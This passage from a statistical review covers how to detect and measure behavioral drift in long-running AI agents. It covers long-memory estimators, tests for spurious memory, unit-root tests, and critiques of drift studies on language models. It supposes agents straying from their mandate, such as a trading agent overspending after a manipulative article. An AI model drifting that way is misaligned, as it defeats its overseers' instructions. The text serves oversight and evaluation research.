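Maraun, Rust and Timmer (2004) argue in *Tempting long-memory* that DFA detects long memory when it is present but can also find it in series that don't have it, despite the method's reputation for coping with changing series. They added together three AR(1) series whose correlations fade over about 3 days, 21 days and 1.5 years. In a record of 70,492 days, the DFA slope at long windows was indistinguishable from that of a long-memory series with an exponent of 0.6. The slope settled at 0.5 only when they simulated a million days. They recommend fitting the slope separately in many short ranges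 of window length, because bends are hard to see on a log-log plot and fitting a single line gives an exponent even when the plot isn't straight.

### What could shift an agent's score

Several ordinary events in a long run could change the average score. When the context window fills up, many harnesses replace old text with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out part of the mandate, the score could jump at that step. If compaction happens at regular intervals, the score might instead rise and fall in a cycle. A note the agent writes to its memory file could shift the score until the agent edits the note.

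A new phase of the task can also shift the score, and steadily harder subtasks can give it a trend. In both cases, the agent might have behaved the same way at step 1 if it had faced the same work. The change in the task is a confounder, so it would be wrong to call the change in the score drift before comparing the agent's behavior on similar work at different steps.

The provider may also change the model behind an agent without announcing it. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, cite a radiology study that found month-to-month changes in hosted models. They also cite their own earlier finding that scores on physics problems differed significantly between two samples taken six weeks apart. An overseer would want to know about such a change, but its cause would lie outside the agent's run.

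Researchers have yet to measure most of these effects in a step-by-step drift score, but evaluators are better placed to account for them than hydrologists because a harness can log every compaction, memory write and change of task. Evaluators can include these events in a model of the mean before estimating d, but leaving one out can again produce spurious long memory. *Detecting long-range dependence for time-varying linear models* (2021) identifies a type of spurious long memory that arises when a regression misspecifies how the mean depends on other variables. If task difficulty affects the score and the evaluator's model ignores it, any slow change in difficulty will remain in the residuals and look like long memory.

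### GPT-4o's daily and weekly rhythms

Tschisgale and Wulff tested whether a fixed model performs equally well at all times. They gave one version of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics problem ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025, with the same prompt and settings. The 6,930 answers averaged 0.632 out of 1, with no significant linear trend over the three months.

Tschisgale and Wulff averaged the ten answers at each time and looked for cycles. Six cycles passed their significance test, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Together these cycles accounted for 20.3% of the variance and moved the score by up to 0.139 from lowest to highest. There was no peak at 24 hours, which they explain by a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends. Such a rhythm should instead produce peaks at about 21 and 28 hours.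 They suggest that providers might save computing power at busy times in ways that lower quality, but they did not test this.

The evidence is weaker than the 20% figure suggests. The study tested almost 90 frequencies, each at the 5% level, so about four would appear significant by chance. The averages also vary about as much as they would if the model never changed. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent answers should have a standard deviation of 0.082, and the reported figures imply 0.083. That leaves little variation for a rhythm to explain. The study also covers only one problem and one older model. A stronger test would use several tasks and compare a hosted model with one running on the researchers' own hardware, as the study proposes.

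Cycles are still worth checking for, since an agent's workload can follow the calendar even if its model does not. If an agent acts about every fifteen minutes, a day is roughly 100 steps. A six-hour run covers only a quarter of a daily cycle, which would look like a trend.

### How the estimators respond

Changes in the mean affect the estimators very differently. The table shows roughly what each would give on average for 1,000 steps of independent noise with one kind of change added. The frequency-based methods use m = 31. The last column is the DFA1 slope between windows of 25 and 250 steps, minus 0.5. For the shift, this value is averaged over where the shift falls relative to the window edges.

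| Change during the run | Log-periodogram | Local Whittle | DFA1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift of one standard deviation | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Steady rise of one standard deviation in total | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 100-step cycle with 20% of the variance | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

The 100-step cycle puts all its power at one frequency, where its power is about 125 times that of the noise. This peak hardly changes the fitted slope in log-periodogram regression, because taking logarithms shrinks it and it lies near the middle of the frequencies used. A cycle as long as the run would raise the estimate by about 0.3, while one at the fast end of the range would lower it by about 0.1. Local Whittle uses the raw values, so a single large peak can dominate its estimate. Cycles faster than the m frequencies used have almost no effect on either method.

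Hu, Ivanov and colleagues, in *Effect of Trends on Detrended Fluctuation Analysis*, worked out how a cycle affects DFA. At short windows, the noise dominates. At somewhat longer windows, the cycle looks like a straight trend and the DFA1 slope rises towards 2. Beyond about one period, the cycle's contribution stops growing and the curve flattens, until the noise dominates again at very long windows. In the table's example, the slope is about 0.95 between windows of 10 and 100 steps but only 0.24 between 100 and 250. A single fitted line would hide this change. Raising the polynomial order doesn't remove the false bend, which remained at every order from 1 to 6 in *Minimizing the effect of sinusoidal trends in detrended fluctuation analysis*.

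The other methods show a cycle in their own ways:

- In rescaled range, the running total swings back after every period, so the slope is too steep for windows shorter than the period and too shallow for longer ones.
- The Allan deviation has a bump at blocks of a little over a third of the period. For the 100-step cycle, it rises from 0.38 noise standard deviations at blocks of 10 steps to 0.54 at 37, then falls to 0.10 at 100, where each block covers a whole cycle.
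- Wavelet regression has a bump at the wavelet length that best matches the cycle. This raises d if the bump is among the longest wavelets used and lowers it if it is among the shortest.
- An ARFIMA model with only a few terms can't describe a narrow peak, so its estimates of d and φ absorb part of the cycle.

If the period is known, the evaluator can remove the cycle before estimating d by subtracting the average score for each hour of the day or week. This requires a log with timestamps and a run that covers several cycles.

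### The detrending dilemma

Removing a gradual trend is harder to justify, because the trend may be the drift the evaluator wants to measure. If the agent's score rises steadily by one standard deviation over the run, DFA2 removes the rise completely and gives an H of about 0.5, so an evaluator who reads only H would miss the drift.

Without detrending, the rise produces a d of about 0.4, which true long memory could also produce in an agent whose average never changes. How strongly DFA1 responds depends on the size of the rise. Hu and colleagues showed that the squared fluctuations of the noise and of an independent trend add up, so the trend dominates only above a certain window length. For a rise of one standard deviation over 1,000 steps, that length is about 360 steps, which is longer than the recommended maximum of 250, so DFA1 would barely register the drift. For a rise of four standard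 deviations, the trend would dominate above about 145 steps and would be obvious.

Kantelhardt and colleagues distinguish trends, which they attribute to external effects such as greenhouse warming, from fluctuations intrinsic to the data. This distinction makes sense for temperature records, but an agent's drift can come from the agent itself. Hu and colleagues warn that an intrinsic trend may be correlated with the fluctuations around it, in which case removing the trend can change the memory in the remaining data.

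Testing directly for a trend requires an estimate of d, which itself requires accounting for any trend. In a 1,000-step run of independent scores, the standard error of the estimated total rise is 0.11 standard deviations, so a rise of one standard deviation would be overwhelming evidence of drift. If the scores have long memory with d = 0.3, the standard error is about 0.47, and the same rise is only just significant.

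One option is to estimate the trend and the long memory together. Qu (2010), in *A Test Against Spurious Long Memory*, cites models by Beran and Feng that combine a smooth trend with an ARFIMA process and fit the two alternately. But in a single run, a flexible trend can follow the slow swings of a long-memory series.

Rerunning the agent is a better solution. For an agent with d = 0.3, averaging 20 independent runs reduces the standard error of the total rise from 0.47 to about 0.11. The evaluator can report the average rise as drift and estimate d after subtracting the runs' shared average, as in the previous section. But a shift that occurs at a different step in each run remains after this subtraction and can still create spurious memory.

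### Tests of true against spurious long memory

The null hypothesis of Qu's test is stationary long memory, and the alternative is that shifts or a smooth trend have contaminated the series. The evaluator doesn't need to know the number of shifts or the shape of the trend.

It works because level shifts and trends affect only about the lowest √n frequencies, or about 32 in a 1,000-step run. The spectrum is steep at those frequencies and, if the noise is independent, flat above them. With true long memory, the spectrum follows one power law throughout the low frequencies. This is also why the estimate for the run with one shift fell from 0.79 to 0.23 as m increased.

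To run the test, the evaluator estimates d by local Whittle with m = n^0.7, which is 125 frequencies for 1,000 steps. The fitted power law predicts the power at each frequency. The statistic adds up the relative errors of these predictions, starting from the lowest frequency, and takes the largest total:

W = max over k of |Σ v(j) · (I(λ(j))/fitted power − 1)| / √(Σ v(j)²)

The first sum runs from j = 1 to k and the second from 1 to m. The weight v(j) is the logarithm of frequency j minus the average log frequency. Positive and negative errors roughly cancel if the power law fits, but errors accumulate if a shift has made the lowest frequencies too strong. The maximum excludes values of k below 2% or 5% of m, where the total is unreliable. An R package on R-universe computes W for both cutoffs.

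Strong short memory can also make the power law fit badly. One of Qu's simulations used a true long-memory series of 500 values with an added autoregressive coefficient of 0.8. The test wrongly rejected the null hypothesis of long memory 35% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Qu therefore fits a small ARFIMA model first and filters out its short-memory part, which brings the error rate close to the intended level.

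In simulations with 500 to 9,000 values, Qu's test was the most powerful of six tests against five of the six alternatives once the series had 3,000 values. It also rejected stationary long memory in two shorter series, 612 months of US inflation and 1,632 months of northern-hemisphere temperatures, but not in 2,960 days of exchange-rate volatility. A series can have both long memory and shifts, so a rejection doesn't rule out long memory. Qu suggests locating the shifts, estimating d separately between them, and testing whether d is zero in every segment. For an agent, the harness log may already show where to divide the run.

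Parts of a long-memory series have the same d as the whole, so Shimotsu's 2006 sample-splitting test takes a constant d as its null hypothesis. Its statistic measures how much local Whittle estimates differ between equal parts of the run. In the example with one shift halfway, each quarter of the run would give an estimate near 0, while the whole run gives about 0.5. But a quarter of a 1,000-step run has only 250 steps. With 31 frequencies in each quarter, the estimates from two quarters would have to differ by about 0.3 to be significant. In Qu's simulations, the test had low power against series that switched between regimes, and it rejected true long memory up to 11% of the time.

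Shimotsu also proposed differencing the series d times, using the estimated d, and then testing whether the result is stationary. One version of this test detected steady trends very well, so it is a useful complement to Qu's test for gradual drift.

Ohanissian, Russell and Tsay instead average the series over longer and longer blocks. If the series has true long memory, which is their null hypothesis, averaging leaves d unchanged, so their test compares log-periodogram estimates of d at several block lengths. The test had the most accurate false-alarm rate in Qu's comparison, but it needs far too much data for most agents. Its power was 1 with 610,304 values, but with 9,000 values it detected spurious memory in only 11% to 46% of series, depending on the type.

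| Test | Null hypothesis | What it compares | Length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu | Stationary long memory | Observed power with the fitted power law | Best from about 3,000 values, sometimes enough with 600 |
| Shimotsu's splitting | d is the same throughout | Estimates of d from equal parts | Thousands, with low power against switching regimes |
| Ohanissian, Russell and Tsay | True long memory | Estimates of d at different block lengths | Hundreds of thousands |

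Low-frequency trimming reduces the bias but is not a test. The evaluator leaves out the lowest frequencies, where shifts and trends have most of their power. For the run with one shift, leaving out the lowest 10 of 89 frequencies cuts the average log-periodogram estimate from 0.23 to 0.06 but almost doubles the standard error, from 0.07 to 0.13. Trimming also discards the slowest cycles, which are the best evidence of true long memory, and gives more weight to faster ones, where short memory has more influence.

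The test in *On discriminating between long-range dependence and changes in mean*, by Berkes and colleagues, reverses the hypotheses. Its null hypothesis is short memory with a change in the mean, and its alternative is long memory. It estimates where the mean changed, then checks whether the running totals on either side still vary too much for a short-memory series. *The Long Memory of Order Flow in the Foreign Exchange Spot Market* (2015) gives 1.72 as the 1% critical value for long series. Using this test together with Qu's is sensible because they have different null hypotheses. If neither test rejects, the run is probably too short to distinguish the two explanations.

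Later tests handle more general cases. The test in *Detecting long-range dependence in non-stationary time series* (2013) allows short-range behavior to change over time, and with suitable settings its false-alarm rate was reasonable from about 512 values. *A Multivariate Test Against Spurious Long Memory* (Sibbertsen, Leschinski and Busch, 2017) extends Qu's approach to several series at once, which could suit an evaluator who records several scores at each step. But the order-flow paper states that no test can rule out every unknown form of nonstationarity, and *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) still calls it a challenge to tell long memory and nonstationarity apart. Most public agent runs are much too short for any of these tests.

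### A high estimate as an alarm

An overseer might not care whether the memory is spurious. A shift, a trend and a slow cycle can all raise the estimate of d, so a high value could warn that something about the agent is changing slowly. Diebold and Inoue doubt that the labels "true" and "spurious" mean much when shifts are rare, since a long-memory model and a model with shifts then describe the same phenomenon, and long memory may still be a convenient summary for forecasting.

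The log-periodogram estimate of d is much worse at detecting a simple shift in the mean than a comparison of averages. Suppose the mean rises by 0.3 standard deviations halfway through a 1,000-step run of independent scores. The averages of the two halves then differ by almost five standard errors, but the estimate of d with m = 31 rises to only about 0.2, or 1.4 standard errors above zero. A high d also doesn't show whether the agent got better or worse.

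The estimate of d is more useful when an agent changes repeatedly but ends up near where it began. If the agent keeps switching between careful and careless modes, the two halves of a run may have the same average. Diebold and Inoue's simulations suggest that the estimate would often detect such switching within a few hundred steps.

Even then, the alarm needs a baseline, because an agent may have a high d when nothing is wrong. An evaluator could compare the estimate with those from ordinary runs of the same agent on the same kind of task. *Detection of non-constant long memory parameter* (Lavancier, Leipus and colleagues, 2011) describes a test for an increase in d within one run. The test compares how much the running total varies early and late in the series, and its null hypothesis allows any constant d above −0.5. A rise in d could mean that the agent has started to recover more slowly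 from its mistakes, or that the mean of the series has begun to shift. The evaluator would have to read the trajectory to find out which.

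## Testing whether deviations accumulate or fade

Suppose the trading agent overspends against its mandate at step 400 and the overseer does nothing. The drift score might return to normal at the next step, recover over several hundred steps, or stay high until the run ends. Two standard tests cover the extremes. The Dickey-Fuller test starts from the assumption that deviations are permanent, and the KPSS test from the assumption that they fade quickly. The memory parameter d covers the range in between.

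### The Dickey-Fuller regression

To run the Dickey-Fuller test, the evaluator regresses each change in the score on the score just before it:

x(t) − x(t−1) = a + b · x(t−1) + ε(t)

If a and b are both 0, the score is a random walk. For an AR(1) series, b equals φ − 1, so φ = 0.8 gives b = −0.2, and a fifth of any deviation disappears at each step. If b is −1, the last deviation has no effect on the next score. Below −1, the score overshoots the mean, −a/b. Dolado, Gonzalo and Mayoral (2002) note in *A Fractional Dickey-Fuller Test for Unit Roots* that b has to lie between −2 and 0 to rule out explosive behavior, because below −2 each overshoot is larger than the deviation before it.

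The null hypothesis is a random walk, and the evaluator rejects it if the t-statistic of b is negative enough. The usual t-tables don't apply, because estimates of b tend to be negative even when the true value is 0. In any finite run, every score after the highest is lower and every score after the lowest is higher, so a random walk seems to return towards its middle. Tables from Hamilton's textbook, which Wuertz coded for the statistics language R, imply that about 95% of random walks with 25 values give a negative b.

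MacKinnon (2010), in *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests*, simulated the test for 30 sample sizes from 20 to 1,400 and fitted a formula to the results. For T changes, the 5% critical value is

−2.862 − 2.89/T − 4.23/T² − 40.0/T³

The 5% critical value for the Dickey–Fuller test with a constant is about −2.86 for a long run and −3.02 for 20 changes, compared with −1.64 in the normal table. The test assumes the shocks ε are independent. If they are not, the evaluator adds earlier changes to the regression until the remaining errors look like white noise.

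### The KPSS test

The Dickey-Fuller test can miss slow accumulation when the score is noisy. Suppose the agent's underlying level follows a random walk with small steps (standard deviation 0.05), and each score adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. After 1,000 steps, the level has typically moved 1.6 noise standard deviations from where it began, and it has no tendency to return. But the noise doesn't carry over from one score to the next, so the estimate of b averages about −0.74, with a t-statistic near −24. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that deviations fade within a few steps, even though changes in the underlying level persist. Correcting for this would require including dozens of earlier score changes in the regression.

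The test of Kwiatkowski, Phillips and colleagues (1992), in *Testing the null hypothesis of stationarity*, known as KPSS, uses this same model of a random walk plus stationary noise. Its null hypothesis is that the random walk's steps have zero variance, so the level never moves. The evaluator subtracts the mean from the scores, forms the running total S(t), and computes

KPSS = Σ S(t)² / (n² · long-run variance)

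The long-run variance includes autocovariances at the first few lags, as in Lo's version of rescaled range. *kpsstest* (Kagalwala, 2022) gives a 5% critical value of 0.461 for long series, or 0.148 if the evaluator first removes a straight-line trend. In the noisy example, the statistic is usually several times the critical value, so KPSS is the better of the two tests for detecting slow accumulation under noise.

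However, KPSS performs poorly when short memory is strong. *Size and power of tests of stationarity in highly autocorrelated time series* found that, depending on how one estimates the long-run variance, the test either rejects stationarity too often when deviations fade or is poor at detecting a random walk.

Simulations in *Unit-Root Tests and the Burden of Proof* (Amano and van Norden, 1992) suggest that using a stationarity test alongside a unit-root test can reduce wrong conclusions. Together, the two tests have four possible outcomes.

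| | KPSS does not reject | KPSS rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Dickey-Fuller rejects** | Deviations fade quickly | Fractional d, a moving mean, or a slow random walk under noise |
| **Dickey-Fuller does not reject** | Too little data to tell | Random walk, or close to one |

Dolado and colleagues report that economists often reject both hypotheses, which is one reason they turned to fractional models. But a level shift can produce the same result. In the previous section's run of 1,000 independent scores with a one-standard-deviation shift halfway through, b is about −0.8 and the KPSS statistic with 10 lags is about 5.6. Both tests reject decisively, even though d is 0 on both sides of the shift.

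### Answers between the extremes

Estimating d shows how quickly deviations fade. Hualde and Nielsen show that in the simplest fractional model, the share of a shock that remains after k steps is close to k^(d−1)/Γ(d), where Γ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial.

| Steps since the shock | AR(1), φ = 0.8 | d = 0.3 | d = 0.7 | d = 0.9 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1 |
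| 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 100 | effectively 0 | 0.013 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 1,000 | effectively 0 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 1 |

With d = 0.9, every deviation fades in theory, but nearly half of it remains after 1,000 steps. For most agent runs, that is as bad as a random walk, in which deviations never fade.

A score with d between 0.5 and 1 has no stable spread because new shocks arrive faster than the effects of old ones fade. Its variance grows in proportion to t^(2d−1), where t is the number of steps. If d is 0.7 and the agent starts at its usual level, its typical distance from that level is about 3 times the size of one shock after 100 steps and 4.8 times after 1,000. For a random walk, the figures are 10 and 32. An overseer of such an agent could wait for any single lapse to fade, but couldn't assume that the agent's behavior would stay within a fixed range.

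The ordinary Dickey-Fuller test has low power against these cases. Dolado and colleagues improve it by regressing the change in the score on the previous score after fractional differencing with a chosen d, instead of on the previous score itself. The coefficient is 0 if the score is a random walk, and d − 1 if its memory parameter is the chosen d. With enough data, the test detects fractional memory even if the evaluator chooses the wrong d between 0 and 1.

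A confidence interval for d is often more informative than any of these tests. With 1,000 steps and a standard error of 0.06, an estimate of 0.7 has an interval of 0.58 to 0.82, which excludes both a random walk (d = 1) and a stationary series (d < 0.5). With 200 steps the interval is 0.48 to 0.92, so the evaluator could rule out a random walk but not quite a stationary series. Short memory, noise and a moving mean can still bias the estimate.

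### The restoring force in *Drift No More?*

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that drift over a conversation settles at a stable level instead of accumulating. They argue that a restoring force pulls the model back when it strays.

The drift score, D, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a model's predictions from GPT-4.1's. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is 0 when they are identical. At each turn, both models receive the same conversation so far, and D compares the probabilities they give to possible next tokens.

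Dongre and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model had to rewrite a passage over eight turns, always as three bullet points in a formal academic tone and within a word limit. The user's requests increasingly conflicted with those rules, for example by asking for a personal anecdote. The second used τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, with conversations of roughly ten turns. The tested models played the customer, with a goal such as exchanging a keyboard, so the results concern simulated users and not the agents serving them. In some runs, the researchers reminded the model of its original instructions at two fixed turns.

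They tested for a restoring force by regressing the change in D on D, with intercept a and slope b, which is the same as the Dickey-Fuller regression. They took a negative b as a sign of a restoring force and −a/b as the equilibrium. The table shows their results, with each R² (the share of variance the regression explains) converted to a t-statistic in the last column.

| Model | Reminders | b | Equilibrium | R² | Rank correlation | t |
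|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.957 | 1.8 | 0.494 | −0.321 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.250 | 0.6 | 0.626 | −0.893 | −2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | −1.049 | 14.8 | 0.494 | −0.750 | −2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.007 | 15.7 | 0.278 | −0.536 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | −1.432 | 20.4 | 0.723 | −0.893 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.444 | 17.6 | 0.538 | −0.821 | −2.4 |

The conversion assumes that each regression used seven pairs of values. Eight turns give seven changes, and all six rank correlations are multiples of 1/28, as they must be with seven pairs and no ties.

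### What seven changes can show

The numbers would be very similar if each turn's D were an independent draw around a fixed mean. A high value would usually be followed by a lower one just because most values are lower. In a long series, b would be −1, R² would be 0.5 and the correlation would be −0.71. The correlation follows from a general formula in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, a paper on measuring patients' recovery. With only seven changes, independent draws give an average b of −1.14, with a standard deviation of about 0.36. Five of the six reported slopes are within one standard deviation of that average.

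*Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* recounts that medical researchers made this mistake in many trials of blood-pressure drugs. They found the largest falls in the patients who started highest and concluded that the drugs worked best for them, but the pattern disappeared under a more suitable analysis. Any error in the first measurement shifts the starting value and the calculated change by the same amount in opposite directions, which creates a negative relationship between them.

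For a random walk with seven changes and normally distributed shocks, the estimated slope b averages −0.53, although the true value is 0. Dongre and colleagues report that b stayed negative across their bootstrap confidence intervals, but one would also expect a negative b from a random walk this short. The Dickey-Fuller critical value is a better standard. MacKinnon's formula gives −3.48 for seven changes, a rough figure because the smallest simulated sample had 20. Only Llama-3.1-8B without reminders falls below it, with a t-statistic of −3.6.

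Failing the test doesn't show that D is a random walk either, because the regressions are too short to distinguish deviations that fade immediately from permanent ones. With seven changes, an R² of 0.5 corresponds to a t of −2.2, so even a series with no memory would usually fail.

*Dynamics of a goshawk population across half a century* handles the problem better. Its regression of population growth on population size gave a slope of −0.22, which might mean that crowding limits the birds. But the same regression gave an average slope of −0.11 on simulated populations with no such limit, so the paper reports only some evidence of a weak effect. Dongre and colleagues could have run a similar check by simulating eight-turn random walks and independent draws.

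Other details count against a stable equilibrium. The slope of −2.444 implies an unstable one, since a deviation of 1 would become −1.44 at the next turn and 2.09 at the turn after. The reminders may have caused this slope by pushing D down at fixed turns, which a regression with constant a and b can't represent. Dongre and colleagues say the rank correlations are below −0.7, but two of the six are not. They also say the equilibrium falls consistently with reminders, but Llama-3.1-70B's rises from 14.8 to 15.7. GPT-4.1's equilibrium of 1.8 is also odd, because that model is its own reference and the paper puts its self-divergence below 0.05.

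The paper does show that divergence had no obvious upward trend within eight to ten turns, but this is limited evidence that deviations don't accumulate. For Llama-3.1-70B without reminders, the regression errors have a standard deviation of 4.3. If D varies that much around a straight line, the standard error of its total rise over eight turns is about 4.6, so a rise from 10 to 19 would be only two standard errors. D could also stay flat if GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation, drifted too, though it always had the original goal as well. Conversations of this length also give little indication of what happens much later. Accuracy can collapse in dialogues of 100 turns, as a later section describes.

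The effect of reminders is better supported than the restoring force because it comes from comparing runs with and without reminders. On τ-bench, reminders reduced average KL divergence by 6% to 12%. They also raised the scores given by a judge model, OpenAI's o1, by about half a point or more on a five-point scale, for example from 2.69 to 3.42 for Llama-3.1-70B. The size of the effect on divergence is uncertain because the paper reports inconsistent figures for Llama-3.1-8B, with a fall from 5.83 to 5.39 in the main results and from 0.42 to 0.29 in another table. An overseer can use reminders whether or not a restoring force exists.

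### A reset that did not restore behavior

If deviations fade by themselves, removing their cause should bring the agent back to normal. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested this on an agent with a self-description (a short text setting out its character) and a memory that persists between conversations. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, and GPT-4.1 judged its answers.

The original self-description told the agent to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for short, decisive answers with few caveats. The agent then received five prompts from users who wanted speed and confidence, and it chose what to save to memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original self-description but kept the memory. In each condition the agent answered five questions about risky decisions, such as whether to install a security patch when data were incomplete. The judge scored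 the answers from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Fit with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original self-description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited self-description, no memory | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edited self-description, with memory | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Decisive style rose by 5.0 points and was still 3.4 points above its starting value after the reset. Tallam's hysteresis ratio, the share of a change that remains after its cause is gone, is therefore 0.68. For thoroughness it is 0.94, so the ratio depends heavily on the measure. Decisive style had also reached the top of the scale, so the actual rise may have been larger than 5.0 points, which would make 0.68 too high.

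The experiment is very small, as Tallam acknowledges, with one model family and five questions. The averages are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests the agent answered each question only once, and there are no error bars. More seriously, the cause of the change was still present after the reset. The training prompts contained explicit requests for the decisive style, and one included an instruction to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. An agent that saved this instruction and later acted on it was arguably doing what its users wanted. Tallam also did not test the same prompts with the agent's original self-description, so the edit to that description may have contributed nothing to the lasting change. No condition tested whether behavior recovered after the memory was cleared.

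Still, given this result, how long a deviation lasts probably depends on where the agent stores it. An odd word choice in one reply may have no effect on the next, but a saved note can affect every later answer until someone deletes it. Old text in the context window can have a similar effect, as *Inherited Goal Drift* shows. A single value of d for the whole run would average over deviations that vanish at once and those that persist.

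### Measuring the decay directly

An evaluator can measure how an agent's deviation decays without fitting a time-series model. They copy the trading agent, including its memory, at step 400, then give one copy an article that pushes it to overspend and the other a neutral article. Both copies continue under the same conditions. The average difference in drift score after k more steps, taken over many such pairs, shows how much of the deviation remains.

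This takes many runs if deviations fade slowly. Suppose d is 0.7 and the article moves the score by five times as much as an ordinary shock. About a fifth of that effect would remain after 100 steps, but other shocks would have pushed the copies apart at random, so the evaluator would need about 80 pairs to detect what remains at two standard errors. The evaluator could also clear the memory in some pairs just after the article to see how much of the lasting deviation depends on what the agent saved.

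## Long-range correlations found in language models

No published study appears to have estimated d or H from scores of an agent's goal adherence or persona. The closest evidence comes from other series, such as the text language models write, their internal activations and the size of simulated agent communities. A language model that reads only a fixed amount of text can't have long memory in the strict sense.

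### The finite-window argument

A language model reads at most a fixed number of tokens, its context window. Once the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest one, and the next token depends only on the text still in the window. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that the model is therefore a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current state. The state is the text in the window, so a model with a window of K tokens and a vocabulary of T tokens has about T^K possible states.

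The model also gives every token some probability, however small, so any full window of text can turn into any other within K tokens. Zekri and colleagues prove that the chain then settles into a single long-run distribution, whatever the prompt was. After n tokens, the probability of each state differs from its long-run value by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of complete windows in n tokens and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K tokens. By a standard result about such chains, the autocorrelation of any score calculated from the window must eventually shrink exponentially. The score therefore has short memory, and its true d is 0.

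This bound is of little use for evaluating a real run because ε is extremely small. GPT-3 has more than 10^9,600 possible windows, so ε is below 10^(−9,600), and the bound stays close to 1 until the model has written about 10^9,600 tokens. A model may forget much faster than the bound requires. Zekri and colleagues trained a toy model with two tokens and a window of three. It settled after about 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2, but had not settled after a million at temperature 0.2. When a model's output is nearly deterministic, the effects of its starting text can therefore last hundreds of thousands of times longer than the window, even though the model technically has short memory.

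The argument also applies only once the window is full. An agent that adds 500 tokens per step takes 2,000 steps to fill a window of a million tokens, and until then every later step can depend directly on the first.

Some common settings break the condition that every token is possible. Many systems never sample the least likely tokens, and at temperature 0 a model always picks the most likely one. The chain may then have several groups of states that it cannot leave once it enters them, such as endless loops. If the early text determines which group the chain enters, the effect of that text never fades.

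### Memory outside the window

An agent's next action depends on its context window, its memory files and its environment, which for the trading agent includes its holdings and the market. If all of these have a limited size, and the agent can get from any state to any other, the same argument applies to this larger system. Forgetting can take much longer, though, because a saved note may stay in a file long after the text that led to it has left the window. If the files can grow without limit, the number of states is no longer finite and the argument fails.

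The environment can also have long memory. If market volatility has long memory and the trading agent takes more risk in volatile periods, the agent's drift score could have long memory too, even if the agent remembers nothing.

A mix of short-memory influences can look like long memory, as in the dispute over human response times. For example, this could happen if 34% of a score's variance came from an influence whose correlation falls to 37% in 3 steps, 10% from one that takes 30 steps to fall that far, 9% from one that takes 300, and the remaining 47% from independent noise.

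| Lag | Long memory, d = 0.3 | Three short-memory influences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

The two series have almost the same correlations up to lag 100, and a run of 1,000 steps is too short to tell them apart reliably.

### What a model needs to represent long memory

Song (2026), in *The Cost of Long Memory*, calculates how many exponentials a model needs to forecast a series in which the influence of the past fades as a power law. The model stores r numbers and updates them linearly at each step, which gives it a memory made of r exponentials. Song measures error as the amount by which the model's squared error in predicting the next value exceeds that of the best possible forecast. With the best choice of exponentials, this error shrinks roughly as e^(−c√r), where c is a constant, so the number of exponentials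 needed grows as the square of log(1/error). Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes about four times as many exponentials, so a model with a small state can closely imitate long memory.

Song also calculates how much accuracy a forecast loses when it uses only the last L values of a long-memory series. The variance of the forecast error is higher than the lowest possible by a fraction of about d²/L. With d = 0.3, that is 0.9% for L = 10 and 0.09% for L = 100. The distant past hardly helps predict the next step, although it strongly affects averages over hundreds of steps. A model can therefore predict the next step well without capturing the series' long memory.

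A stable recurrent model has more trouble following a power law. It reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state. If every update multiplies the difference between any two states by at most ρ, where ρ is below 1, the influence of an input j steps back is at most proportional to ρ^(j−1). The model can follow a power law closely only if ρ approaches 1, where it stops forgetting and is on the edge of instability. Song proves that this is necessary for accurate forecasts but not that it is enough. In Song's experiments, the constrained models could fit an exponential memory almost exactly if its rate matched their own, so the problem is the mismatch in how far back the memory reaches.

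These theorems concern models that forecast a long-memory series. Whether an agent's behavior produces such a series is an empirical question.

### Surprisal in human and generated text

The largest set of measurements uses surprisal, a measure of how improbable each token is under a language model. A token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. In 2024, Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani reported that surprisal in human writing has long-range dependence. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner then compared human writing with more than 240,000 articles generated by Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. The articles included news, science, patents, legislation and encyclopedia entries. The prompts ranged from a short opening passage to long excerpts of the original article.

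They discarded the first 64 tokens of each document, because surprisal behaves differently when the scoring model has little context, and cut the documents to 400 tokens. They then estimated H from time gaps of 8 to 320 tokens. Human text had an H of about 0.65. Text from instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests, had a similar H when averaged over all settings. It was about 4% lower than in human text for legislation and 7% higher for scientific articles. But the models' H varied much more between settings than H in human text.

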